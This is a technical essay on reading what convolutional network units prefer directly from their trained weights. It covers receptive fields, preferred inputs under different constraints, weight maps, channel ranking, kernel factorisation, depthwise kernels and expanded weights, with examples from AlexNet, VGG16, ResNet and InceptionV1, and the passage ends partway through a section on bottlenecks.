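# Reading What an Early Convolutional Unit Prefers from Its Weights

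## Units, kernels and preferred inputs

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Every layer computes many small weighted sums over the output of the layer below, and training on labelled examples sets the weights. The layers nearest the image compute simple things, such as whether there is an edge at some angle at a given spot, or whether green borders on red there. Since anyone can open the file of trained weights, researchers have tried to read directly from them what a given part of the network responds to. This works in the first layer, and a little algebra shows why. It stops working in the second layer, at least in its simple form.

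Most of the examples come from four networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. VGG16, from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, is deeper, with sixteen weighted layers, and uses only 3 by 3 kernels. ResNet, by Kaiming He and colleagues, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. InceptionV1, from Google, applies kernels of several sizes in parallel and stacks their results.

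### What a unit computes

A colour image reaches the network as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. These are the three input channels. A kernel is a block of weights with a height, a width and one slice per input channel, so a first-layer kernel in AlexNet, at 11 by 11 by 3, holds 363 weights. Lay it over a patch of the image of the same size, multiply each weight by the number under it, add up the products, and add one more learned number, the bias. The result is the response:

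response = w·x + b

Here w is the kernel and x the patch, each written out as a long list of numbers. The response can be negative.

A unit is one kernel at one position. In AlexNet's first layer, each kernel moves across the image in steps of four pixels (the stride), and the same 363 weights and bias produce a response at every position. The grid of responses from one kernel is a feature map, which serves as one input channel of the next layer. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with shapes that physiologists had shown to monkeys. They count 96 distinct kernels in the first layer, each repeated on a 55 by 55 grid, for a total of 290,400 units. Because the units in a grid share a kernel, they examined only the one at the centre.

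The map goes through two more steps before it reaches the next layer. Rectification, or ReLU, replaces every negative response with zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose it for speed. A small test network with ReLU reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh function. Pooling then shrinks the map. AlexNet's pooling takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of neighbours, with blocks spaced two positions apart, and has no weights. The original AlexNet, unlike many later copies, also has a normalisation step between the two, which divides each value by a quantity that grows with the activity of a few other kernels at the same position.

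### How much of the image a unit can reach

A first-layer unit in AlexNet depends on 11 by 11 pixels and nothing else. A second-layer unit reads a 5 by 5 block of pooled values, each of which draws on several first-layer units, each of which draws on its own patch of pixels. The maximum receptive field is the set of all pixels that can reach a unit by some such route. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

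r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, sₗ is its stride, and pooling counts as a layer. Each new window widens the field by its own width less one, times all the strides beneath it. For AlexNet the formula gives these widths:

| Layer | Window | Stride | Maximum receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
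| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 163 |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 2 | 195 |

The receptive field grows much more slowly at the start of VGG16, because the network's windows are small and its convolutions have a stride of one. The field is only 5 pixels wide at the second convolution and 14 at the fourth, but reaches 212 by the last pooling layer. In ResNet and Inception, several paths lead from the image to a given unit, and the widest path determines the size of the field, provided that the paths share a centre. Araujo and colleagues compute a field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the usual input image.

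These sizes are upper limits, and they overstate how much of the input has a real effect on the response. In a stack of two kernels of width three, the five input pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the top unit, so the middle pixel has the most ways to affect the response. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that as the stack grows, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (a bell curve). With n layers, the width of the Gaussian grows only as √n, while the maximum receptive field grows as n. The part of the field that changes the response in practice is called the effective receptive field.

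To measure the effective field, Luo and colleagues took the derivative of one central unit's output with respect to every input pixel. In their tests on artificial networks, they counted a pixel as inside the field if its derivative exceeded about 5% of the value at the centre. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, units near the top had a maximum field of 505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. The proof of the Gaussian result covers positive weights and random weights, so applying it to real kernels needs some care. Luo and colleagues left a proper treatment of negative weights to later work, and say only that the conclusions held up reasonably well in their experiments.

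None of this is needed for a first-layer unit, because the derivative of w·x with respect to a pixel's value is that pixel's weight, whatever the image.

### The best input to a first-layer unit

The size of a unit's receptive field doesn't determine which pattern the unit prefers or where in the field that pattern must lie. *Looking at parameters*, a lecture handout by Fleuret, describes one of AlexNet's first-layer kernels as detecting a dark spot in the top right corner, which specifies both the pattern and its position. A unit's response can depend strongly on the pattern but weakly on its position, or the reverse. The dependence on position is called spatial selectivity.

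In the first layer the kernel settles both at once. Leave out the bias, which adds the same amount for every input and cannot change which one wins. Rectification cannot change the winner either, so long as the winning response is positive. What remains is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Without a limit on x, this sum has no largest value, because doubling x doubles it. The preferred input is therefore defined only under a limit, and it depends on which limit one picks.

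Suppose first that the total energy of the input is fixed, that is, x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = E. Write ‖x‖ for the square root of that sum, the length of x. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that

w·x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w. The geometry makes this plain: w·x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists taken as arrows. Both lengths are fixed, so the angle is all that one can still choose, and the cosine is largest when the arrows point the same way. The best input is therefore √E · w/‖w‖, a rescaled copy of the kernel, and the best value of w·x is ‖w‖√E.

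Suppose instead that each pixel may take any value from −1 to 1. No constraint links the pixels now, so each term of the sum can be maximized separately. A pixel should be 1 where the weight is positive and −1 where it is negative, and its value has no effect where the weight is zero. The best input is therefore the sign of the kernel, and the maximum is the sum of the absolute weights.

The kernel w = (2, −1, 0, 2), for example, has length √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3. With the energy fixed at 1, the best input is w/3, or about (0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.67), which gives a weighted sum of 3. The sign pattern scaled to the same energy, about (0.58, −0.58, 0, 0.58), gives only 2.89. If the pixels are instead limited to the range −1 to 1, the sign pattern (1, −1, 0, 1) is best and gives 5, whereas the kernel scaled until its largest entry hits the limit, (1, −0.5, 0, 1), gives 4.5. A pixel's effect also depends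 on its position, since a lone pixel of value 1 contributes 2 at either end, −1 in the second position and nothing in the third.

The gap can be much larger than the one between 4.5 and 5. For a kernel of AlexNet's size with a single weight of 1 and 362 weights of plus or minus 0.05, the best input under the energy limit is one bright dot on a nearly flat background. Under the pixel limit, it is a full-contrast speckle over the whole field, which produces a response of 19.1, compared with 1.9 for the scaled kernel. The choice of limit can therefore change the answer to "where" as well as "which". Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, writes that the optimal input "is always the kernel itself (up to a positive scaling factor)", but this is true only for fixed energy, not for a fixed pixel range.

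The range of pixel values in real images is limited but not symmetric about zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted the training-set mean from each pixel, so zero stands for average intensity and negative numbers for anything darker. The sign rule still applies, so the best input has the highest allowed value where the weight is positive and the lowest where it is negative. In colour images, the rule applies separately to red, green and blue, so every pixel of the best input is black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow, except where a weight is exactly zero. The kernel drawn as a picture has less extreme colours and shows which weights are large.

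### What the first-layer kernels look like

AlexNet's 96 kernels, drawn as small colour pictures, are among the best-known images in the field. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe kernels selective for orientation and spatial frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are), and various coloured blobs. Many of the blobs are colour-opponent, meaning that one colour raises the response and a contrasting one lowers it. Fleuret gives more specific readings, in which one kernel responds to a round green spot on red, another to a diagonal red strip on blue, and several to plain stripes.

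The original network ran on two graphics processors with few connections between them, so the kernels divided into two groups. In every training run, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the kernels on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely specific to it. The version in the PyTorch library ran on a single processor and has 64 first-layer kernels instead of 96, so a kernel number from one version does not identify the same kernel in the other. Pictures of the kernels can also mislead. Pospisil and colleagues stretched each kernel in their figure separately to its full colour range, which brings out the spatial structure but hides that some kernels have much larger weights than others.

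Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted a Gabor-like function, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out from its centre, to every kernel in AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet's first layer the median error was below 0.04, which they equate to adding about 6% noise to a perfect Gabor patch. Some kernels fitted badly, and these were flat or had no visible structure. First-layer fits were worse in ResNet50 and worst in VGG16. Hadji and Wildes suggest kernel size as the reason, plausibly, since VGG16's kernels are three pixels wide and have hardly any room for a stripe. The algebra still holds for these 27-weight kernels, but the resulting picture is hard to interpret by eye.

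Hadji and Wildes also argue that such kernels come from the mathematics of convolution, whereas most people had assumed they came from the images. An exercise in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, suggests that the images are at least partly responsible. The exercise trains an AlexNet on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing, enlarged eightfold. The first layer learns smooth gradients and broad bars, with no fine edges or colour, much as one would expect from the blurry grey input.

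In the same exercise, ten rounds of training moved the first-layer weights by only about 4% of their starting size, yet the network reached roughly 91% accuracy. Plotted directly, the trained kernels look like the random noise they started from. The best input to such a unit is still its kernel, noise included, even though that kernel looks nothing like a picture of a shirt. A preferred input is the one that produces the largest response under the stated limit, and the derivation does not guarantee that it resembles anything in the data.

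### Why the reading stops at the second layer

The Cauchy-Schwarz argument still holds for a second-layer kernel, but the preferred input it gives is a stack of feature maps rather than an image.

In the original AlexNet, a second-layer kernel measures 5 by 5 by 48, or 1,200 weights. The depth is 48 rather than 96 because each processor passed on only its own half of the first layer. With 48 slices instead of three, the kernel cannot be shown as a colour picture. Each slice is a 5 by 5 grid of weights on some first-layer pattern, and the order of the slices is arbitrary. Adding the slices into a single grid, called a weight map, produces a viewable image, but it merges edges, stripes and blobs into one number per position. Fleuret prints part of the second layer of the PyTorch version, where the kernels are 64 deep, finds it hard to tell what the units do, and recommends constructing an input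 that maximises the response instead.

The maps have also passed through rectification, so they contain no negative numbers, and any negative values in the ideal stack cannot occur. The remaining values cannot be set independently either, because neighbouring first-layer units are eleven pixels wide and only four pixels apart. They share seven columns of pixels, so changing one unit's response usually changes its neighbour's. There may be no image that produces the ideal stack.

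Pooling then discards some information about position. A pooled value is the largest output from nine units, regardless of which unit produced it. In AlexNet, that unit may lie up to four pixels from the middle of the block horizontally, and up to four vertically. A weight in the second-layer kernel therefore refers to an edge somewhere in that neighbourhood.

Fu gives an example where the first-layer account fails. He took unit 132 of AlexNet's second layer and kept only two of its input channels, which come from first-layer kernels for edges of opposite contrast. The unit gave nearly identical outputs for a square and for the same square with light and dark reversed. A weighted sum of pixels cannot do this, because reversing the sign of the input x reverses the sign of w·x. Rectification removed the negative response of the kernel whose contrast didn't match the edge, leaving the positive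 response of the other kernel. No single pattern of pixel weights can represent what a unit like this prefers.

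## Summarising one kernel as a map or a few numbers

We can describe how a second-layer kernel's weights are distributed across the positions and channels of its input without tracing the kernel back to pixels. For AlexNet, any readable summary discards most of the kernel's 1,200 weights, and the methods differ in which ones they discard.

A toy 3 by 3 kernel with three input channels, A, B and C, makes the differences easy to follow. The middle row holds the weights 4, 2, 2 in slices A and B, and 2, 8, 2 in slice C. In every slice, the top and bottom rows each hold half the middle row's values, so all 27 weights are positive. The weights are largest in the left column for channels A and B, and in the centre column for channel C.

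### Collapsing the channels

Write K(i, j, c) for the weight at row i, column j and channel c. The simplest weight map is the signed sum:

S(i, j) = Σ K(i, j, c), summed over c

At the centre of the toy kernel, S is 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. S is the amount by which the response would rise if every channel at that position rose by one. Real images seldom raise all the channels together, since an edge that activates one first-layer kernel usually leaves many others inactive. Opposing weights also cancel in the sum, so a 3 and a −3 at the same position give zero, just as two zeros would.

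Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation:

M(i, j) = Σ |K(i, j, c)|

M shows how much weight of either sign sits at a position, but no longer whether that weight raises or lowers the response. The root of the summed squares discards the sign too:

R(i, j) = √( Σ K(i, j, c)² )

Squaring gives large weights more influence on R. Four weights of 1 and one weight of 4 have the same M, but R is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. For the same M, R is therefore larger at positions where the kernel depends heavily on a few channels. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, R is also the most that a position can add to the response when the squares of its inputs sum to one. Rectified inputs can reach that maximum only if none of the weights there is negative.

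The remaining option is to keep two maps, one for each sign:

P(i, j) = Σ max(K(i, j, c), 0)
N(i, j) = Σ max(−K(i, j, c), 0)

The earlier sums can be calculated from P and N, as S = P − N and M = P + N. In a hidden layer, where rectification has removed all negative inputs, P and N also limit how much a position can change the response. If each input can vary between 0 and 1, the position can raise the response by at most P and lower it by at most N, a total range of M. P and N don't show which channels carry the weight or how evenly they share it.

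The N map is worth keeping alongside P, although most work on these networks concerns what excites a unit. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) argues for studying inhibition too. The standard tools suit inhibition poorly because rectification treats the two signs differently. A unit outputs zero whether an image strongly suppresses it or barely affects it. The N map shows which weights could have caused the suppression, even when the output doesn't show it.

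For the toy kernel the middle rows come out as follows.

| Map | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum S | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Absolute sum M | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Root of summed squares R | 6.0 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Positive only P | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Negative only N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no negative weights, S, M and P are the same map. R peaks in the same place, but more sharply. The centre exceeds the left by 20% in the sums but by 41% in R, because a single channel supplies most of the weight at the centre.

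### From a map to a position and a width

Comparing hundreds of units is usually easier with a few numbers per unit than with a picture of each. Let x be the column, counted from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and y the row. The peak is the position of the map's largest value. In the toy kernel, the peak is at the centre, x = 0. It is easy to find, but it can only fall on a grid position, and a small change to one weight can move it by a whole step.

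The centre of mass uses every value. Its horizontal coordinate is

x̄ = Σ x·M(x, y) / Σ M(x, y)

with the sums taken over all positions, and the vertical one has the same form. In the toy kernel x̄ = (12 − 20)/56, or −0.14, slightly left of centre. The formula needs a map without negative values, so the choice between M, R, P and N comes before it. It also assumes a single concentration of weight. If a kernel had one lump at its left edge and another at its right, the centre of mass would fall between them, perhaps where there is no weight at all.

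Fitting a two-dimensional Gaussian gives a width as well as a position:

G(x, y) = h · exp( −(x − x₀)²/2σₓ² − (y − y₀)²/2σᵧ² )

Here h is the height, (x₀, y₀) the centre, and σₓ and σᵧ the horizontal and vertical widths. A program adjusts these five numbers to minimise the summed squared difference between G and the map. Adding an angle for tilted lumps and a constant background brings the total to seven. Seven numbers are many to estimate from the nine values of a 3 by 3 map, the largest that any VGG16 kernel provides. The 25 values of an AlexNet second-layer map constrain the fit better.

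The five-number Gaussian happens to fit the toy map exactly, with x₀ = −0.29, σₓ = 1.07 and σᵧ = 0.85. Its centre lies about twice as far to the left as the centre of mass, because the fitted curve continues past the kernel's left edge, while the centre of mass counts only the weights inside the kernel. Neighbouring positions in AlexNet's second-layer input are eight pixels apart, so the peak and the Gaussian centre would differ by a little over two pixels. For a kernel like this one, the peak, the centre of mass or the Gaussian centre would do.

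### Ranking the channels

Instead of collapsing the slices, one can keep them separate and show only the most important ones. A common measure of a channel's importance is the length of its slice:

L(c) = √( Σ K(i, j, c)² ), summed over i and j

In the toy kernel, L is 6 for A, 6 for B and 10.4 for C, so C ranks first. One then draws the top slices as small multiples, a row or grid of small maps with one colour for positive weights and another for negative.

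The maps mean little without labels. Fleuret's second-layer grid has none, and it shows the first fifteen channels of each kernel in numerical order, regardless of how large their weights are. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) shows channels with large weights and puts a feature visualisation beside each map. This is an image that a program has adjusted, starting from noise, until it strongly excites the unit behind that channel. The paper compares these images to the variable names that an engineer assigns when working out what a compiled program does. Like a variable name, an image can be a poor description, and any error in it affects how we read every kernel that uses the channel.

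A labelled grid can show structure that is lost in a single map. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, InceptionV1's first block of parallel kernels, that respond to fine texture on one side of their field and smooth or coarse texture on the other. For unit 110, most of the channels with large weights fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other has the reverse. The pictures show fine textures for one group and coarse ones for the other. All the detectors have the same two groups of channels, arranged at different angles.

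Ranking channels by weight has a flaw, because the size of a weight depends on the scale of the channel it multiplies. Suppose we multiply a first-layer kernel and its bias by ten, then divide the second-layer weights applied to its output by ten. Rectification and max pooling preserve the factor of ten, so without AlexNet's normalisation step, the network would give the same output as before for every image. The channel would still drop down the ranking because its second-layer weights are smaller.

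One correction is to measure each channel's mean activity m(c), its average output over many images, and multiply:

W(i, j) = Σ K(i, j, c) · m(c)

The rescaling above leaves this product unchanged. If each channel's mean is the same at every position, the values of W over the whole kernel, plus the bias, add up exactly to the unit's mean response. If A and B in the toy kernel average 2 and C averages 1, the middle row of W becomes 18, 16, 10. The peak moves from the centre to the left, and the centre of mass moves from −0.14 to −0.18. The channel ranking also changes, because the corrected slice lengths are 12 for A and B and still 10.4 for C.

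Multiplying by a channel's mean activity shows which inputs make up the typical response, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the channel's output varies, is a better multiplier for finding which inputs change the response. A channel that is always on at about the same level adds a constant to the response, much as the bias does, so it does not help distinguish one image from another. Multiplying by the standard deviation would put such a channel near the bottom. Both multipliers require running the network on images, so the result no longer depends on the weights alone.

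### Factoring the kernel

Weight maps merge all the channels and small multiples keep them apart. Factorisation is a compromise, in which channels with similar spatial patterns share a map. The first step is to lay the kernel out as a matrix X, with one row per position and one column per channel. AlexNet's second-layer kernel becomes a 25 by 48 matrix. The aim is to approximate it by a few products:

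X(p, c) ≈ s₁(p)·h₁(c) + s₂(p)·h₂(c) + …

where p is a position. Each s is a spatial map, and each h is a recipe listing how much of each channel goes with that map. Three such pairs take 3 × (25 + 48) = 219 numbers in place of 1,200.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the pairs one at a time. It first finds the recipe h, with squared entries adding up to one, whose map Xh has the greatest length. That length is the first singular value. It then subtracts the product of that map and recipe from X and repeats the process on what remains. After k rounds, the total squared error is the smallest that any k pairs can achieve.

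The toy kernel needs only two pairs, since A and B have identical slices. The first has the recipe 0.42 A + 0.42 B + 0.80 C and accounts for 84% of the summed squared weights. The middle row of its map is 5.0, 8.1, 3.3, which resembles the signed sum. The second has the recipe 0.57 A + 0.57 B − 0.60 C, and the middle row of its map is 3.4, −2.5, 1.1. This recipe and map both contain negative numbers, although the kernel has none. SVD requires each recipe to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and a recipe perpendicular to an all-positive one must mix signs. A reader who interpreted the second pair on its own might wrongly conclude that channel C suppresses the unit.

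Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) drops the perpendicular requirement and instead forbids negative numbers. Ordinary NMF forbids them in both the maps and the channel recipes, so it cannot represent a kernel with negative weights. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version in which the channel recipe must be positive but the spatial map may have both signs, according to a note in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Each factor therefore combines channels without subtracting any of them, and a negative value in its map means that this combination lowers the response at that position.

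The computation can alternate between the maps and the recipes. It starts with arbitrary positive recipes and finds the maps that best reproduce X, then holds those maps fixed and finds the best recipes with no negative numbers. It repeats these two steps until the error stops falling. A program that only does ordinary NMF can do something similar if one first splits X into its positive part and the size of its negative part. One stacks the two parts so that they share the same recipes, factors the result, and subtracts the negative half of each map from the positive half. RDocumentation's *nneg* page lists an R function for the split, posneg, and another that reverses it.

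For the toy kernel, a one-sided factorisation can return exactly the description given at the start, with one factor for A + B, whose middle row is 4, 2, 2, and another for C alone, with 2, 8, 2. But A + B + C with 4, 2, 2 and C alone with −2, 6, 0 reproduce the kernel just as well, and the −2 is again a negative number that isn't in the weights. The stacking method rules out this solution because the negative half is empty, so neither map can contain negative numbers. It still allows others, such as A + B + ½C with 4, 2, 2 and C alone with 0, 7, 1. Which solution a program returns can depend on where it starts, so it makes sense to run it several times.

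Voss and colleagues reduce each kernel to three factors and show the factors' maps as the red, green and blue channels of one small picture. The pictures for a sample of ten units with 5 by 5 kernels, from a later block of InceptionV1, show clear spatial shapes. Voss and colleagues offer this as a quick check that units have learned something, but acknowledge that it reveals little about what the units do. The assignment of factors to colours is arbitrary, so Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, needed a rule to keep it consistent across units.

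That rule let Petrov and colleagues survey whole layers at a glance. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the kernels show horizontal stripes, meaning their weights vary from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no such stripes. When the researchers trained networks on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too, so they reflect something in the photographs and not a plotting error.

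Factoring several kernels together can identify parts that they share. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* jointly factored the weights of six detectors into two components. The picture for one shows generic fine texture, and the picture for the other shows generic coarse texture. In tests with wave patterns of many frequencies and angles, one component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both mostly ignored the angle. Their spatial maps were nearly opposite in sign.

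Part of this tidiness could come from InceptionV1's design. Between the two layers is a bottleneck, a narrow layer that reduces many channels to a few, so the weights the team factored were already a product of two smaller sets. The team noted this and repeated the analysis on AlexNet's second layer and on layers of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. They found similar fine and coarse factors in all three networks, so the bottleneck alone is unlikely to explain them.

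Voss and colleagues list several drawbacks of factors. A factor can mix unrelated things, as in a unit that detects object boundaries, where one factor groups the channels for fine-to-coarse transitions with those for coarse-to-fine transitions. Factors also fit badly with rectification, because the network rectifies each channel separately, not combinations of channels. And because each kernel's factors combine channels in their own way, factors from different kernels are hard to compare until one converts them back into channels. Ranking has a comparable weakness, since it ignores the long tail of small weights.

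### The weights at one position

A kernel can also be read one position at a time. The weights K(i, j, ·) at each position define a weighted combination of channels. Voss and colleagues generate a feature visualisation for each combination and arrange the images in the shape of the kernel. In their example, a unit for cars deeper in InceptionV1, the grid shows windows in the upper part and wheels below.

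In the toy kernel, the recipe is (4, 4, 2) at the left of the middle row and (2, 2, 8) at the centre. The left-hand picture would therefore mostly show whatever excites A and B, and the central one whatever excites C. These pictures keep more information than a weight map, since they show both position and content.

A single picture also cannot properly show two very different features that both have large weights at the same position, as Voss and colleagues point out. Negative weights are mostly invisible too. The program that makes the picture maximises a weighted sum of channel outputs. These outputs cannot go below zero, so the program can at best reduce a negatively weighted channel's output to zero. A feature that would suppress the unit is therefore absent from the picture, and a viewer cannot notice its absence without the N map or the separate slices.

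### Kernels that are already maps

In a depthwise convolution, each kernel has a single input channel, and a separate 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the channels. A depthwise kernel can therefore be shown directly as a map of its signed weights, with no channels to collapse. Many newer networks use depthwise convolutions, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, but AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet and InceptionV1 do not.

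Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million trained depthwise kernels at each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled it to length one, and trained a small network to compress each kernel to a single number and reconstruct the kernel from that number. Sweeping the number from 0 to 1 produced a spectrum of shapes, which they labelled by eye. The most common shape in ConvNeXtV2 is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broader one, which gives a positive centre with a negative surround or the reverse. Crosses are the next most common, followed by kernels that are positive on one side and negative on the other, like the first derivative of the bump, and then by second derivatives, which are the rarest.

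The share of kernels that match one of these shapes is 97% to 98% for the small ConvNeXtV2 models, 95% for the small ConvNeXt, 81% for HorNet and 57% for ConvMixer. The criterion is fairly loose. A 7 by 7 kernel counts as a match if its cosine dissimilarity to some reconstructed shape is below 0.3. If that means one minus the cosine, the cosine can be as low as 0.7, and about half of the kernel's squared weights, after subtracting the mean, can remain unexplained. Babaiee and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models have more regular kernels. Their figures are mixed, since a ConvNeXtV2 with 660 million parameters is more accurate than the small ones but only 82% of its kernels match.

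Small kernels fit the scheme less well. Some 5 by 5 kernels show a solid square pushed into one corner. The compression method did not work well on 3 by 3 kernels, so Babaiee and colleagues used a simpler grouping method on those in MobileNetV3 and again found centre-surround and one-sided shapes.

They saw no such order in random samples of ordinary convolution kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. But the factored pictures from InceptionV1 show clear shapes, so ordinary kernels may have a similar regularity that appears only after grouping their channels.

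Reducing a depthwise kernel's map to its total weight discards the spatial pattern. For the one-sided shapes in ConvNeXtV2, the totals cluster around zero because the positive and negative halves balance. Such a kernel barely responds to a uniform input but can respond strongly to an edge. The full map shows where the edge must lie in the kernel's input channel and which side must be stronger, but what that channel responds to in the image depends on all the layers below.

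## Carrying the weights back to pixels

One can turn a second-layer kernel into an image by replacing each channel with a picture of the pattern that excites it, scaled by the weight on that channel. The first-layer kernels are already these pictures. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) drew second-layer units this way in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, five years before AlexNet.

They used a deep belief network, which learns without labels, one layer at a time, by modelling regularities in its data. They trained it on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 14 by 14 pixels, with a penalty that kept every unit inactive most of the time. The first layer learned 400 patterns, which were edges at various angles. To draw a second-layer unit, they multiplied each first-layer pattern by the unit's weight on it and added the results. Most of these weights were close to zero and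 only a few were strongly positive or negative, so each picture combined a handful of edges. Some pictures showed edges lined up into a longer contour, and others showed corners or junctions.

Lee and colleagues then compared the network with V2, the second visual area of the cortex. Ito and Komatsu had recorded from V2 neurons in macaques while showing the animals pairs of lines that met at different angles. Lee and colleagues built the same set of angles, slid each one over the patch to find where a unit responded most, and computed the responses through both layers. About 17% of the model's units responded best to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the recorded neurons. Without the penalty on activity, only 2% of the units did. The model also matched the neurons fairly well in how much either line could change before the response fell below 80% of its peak. In another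 test with arcs, circles and three-armed stars, more units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones and few preferred stars, which agrees with recordings by Hegdé and Van Essen.

This agreement is only weak evidence that the pictures are accurate, because it concerns the network's responses, which Lee and colleagues computed with the nonlinear step between the layers included. For the four units whose angle responses they plot in full, the best stimulus matched the strongest first-layer patterns. But a picture of two lines meeting at a corner doesn't show whether the unit needs both lines or responds to either one. That depends partly on the bias, which the sum leaves out. Ito and Komatsu found both kinds of neuron in V2.

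### Shifting and adding the kernels

Every first-layer unit in that network covered the whole patch, so Lee and colleagues could add the patterns directly. In a convolutional network, each position in the second-layer kernel corresponds to a different place in the image, and the first-layer kernels have to move there before one adds them. Write F_c(u, v) for the weight of first-layer kernel c at pixel row u and column v, and count it as zero outside the kernel's window. The picture is then

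E(u, v) = Σ K(i, j, c) · F_c(u − s·i, v − s·j), summed over i, j and c

where K is the second-layer kernel and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. One computes the sum separately for red, green and blue.

In AlexNet, s is 8, the product of the first layer's stride (4) and the pooling stride (2). A weight of 0.5 on a channel adds a half-strength copy of its kernel, and the same weight one column over adds that copy eight pixels further right. The kernels are eleven pixels wide, so neighbouring copies overlap by three pixels. Five in a row span 4 × 8 + 11 = 43 pixels. This is less than the maximum receptive field of 51 because the formula puts one copy at each position and leaves out the other eight units in the pooling window. Averaging nine shifted copies instead of using one brings the width to 51.

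VGG16 has a stride of one and no pooling between its first two layers, so the picture measures 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 numbers. The second-layer kernel has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. At least 501 independent changes to the kernel would therefore leave the picture unchanged. Many of them would alter what the unit does once rectification is restored, so two VGG16 units with the same picture can behave quite differently.

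Fu and his laboratory used a similar sum on AlexNet's second layer to study border ownership, where a unit's response to an edge depends on which side of the edge the object lies. Fu says that Lee and colleagues extended the method to a third layer in 2009, with the model of *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, which shares its kernels across positions. Fu objects that the method ignores rectification. For example, unit 132 combines two kernels of opposite contrast, and the sum would be blank if those kernels were exact negatives and had equal weights.

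### Expanded weights

The same idea works between any two layers. If the steps between them were linear, multiplying the weights of the successive layers would give a single set of weights connecting the later layer directly to the earlier one. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues call this product the expanded weights, and they use it even though the steps are not linear.

A unit's expanded weights can be computed as a gradient. One makes a copy of the network that omits each nonlinear step or replaces it with the closest linear one. The unit's response in that copy is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to any pixel is that pixel's expanded weight, whatever the image. One backward pass from the unit produces all the weights. Stopping the pass at a hidden layer gives a kernel over that layer's channels instead of an image. Where several routes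 connect two layers, as in ResNet and InceptionV1, the gradient sums the products of the weights along each route. This method also doesn't require knowing the name under which a program stores each layer's weights.

The simplest substitute for rectification is to pass every response on unchanged, including negative ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses this substitute and admits that it does not approximate the network's behaviour very well. The paper defends it as a guide to how a later unit's response would have changed if the units in between had been active.

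Running the network on images allows a better straight-line substitute for rectification. When a channel's response is normally distributed across images, the line that best fits its rectified value has a slope equal to the fraction of images on which the response is positive. That slope is ½ for a response centred on zero and 0.1 for one that is positive on a tenth of the images. Using a slope of 1 for every channel therefore overstates the channels that are rarely active relative to those that usually are.

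Max pooling needs a different replacement, and the natural one is the average over the window. The gradient of a maximum goes entirely to the unit with the largest activation, which can't be identified without an image. If each of the nine units in an AlexNet window is equally likely to have the largest activation, each should receive a ninth of the weight, as it does in an average. The resulting picture is blurrier than any single kernel, as it should be, because pooling discards some information about position.

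### Jumping over a bottleneck

Expansion has been most useful in InceptionV1, which saves computation by placing bottleneck layers of 1 by 1 kernels before its 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 kernels. In mixed3a, the bottleneck on the 5 by 5 branch reduces 192 channels to 16. Because so much has to fit into so few channels, the bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, meaning that a single channel responds to several unrelated things. A weight on such a channel is hard to interpret even when it is drawn clearly.

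Multiplying the two layers together removes the bottleneck from view:

E(i, j, c) = Σ K(i, j, b) · B(b, c), summed over b

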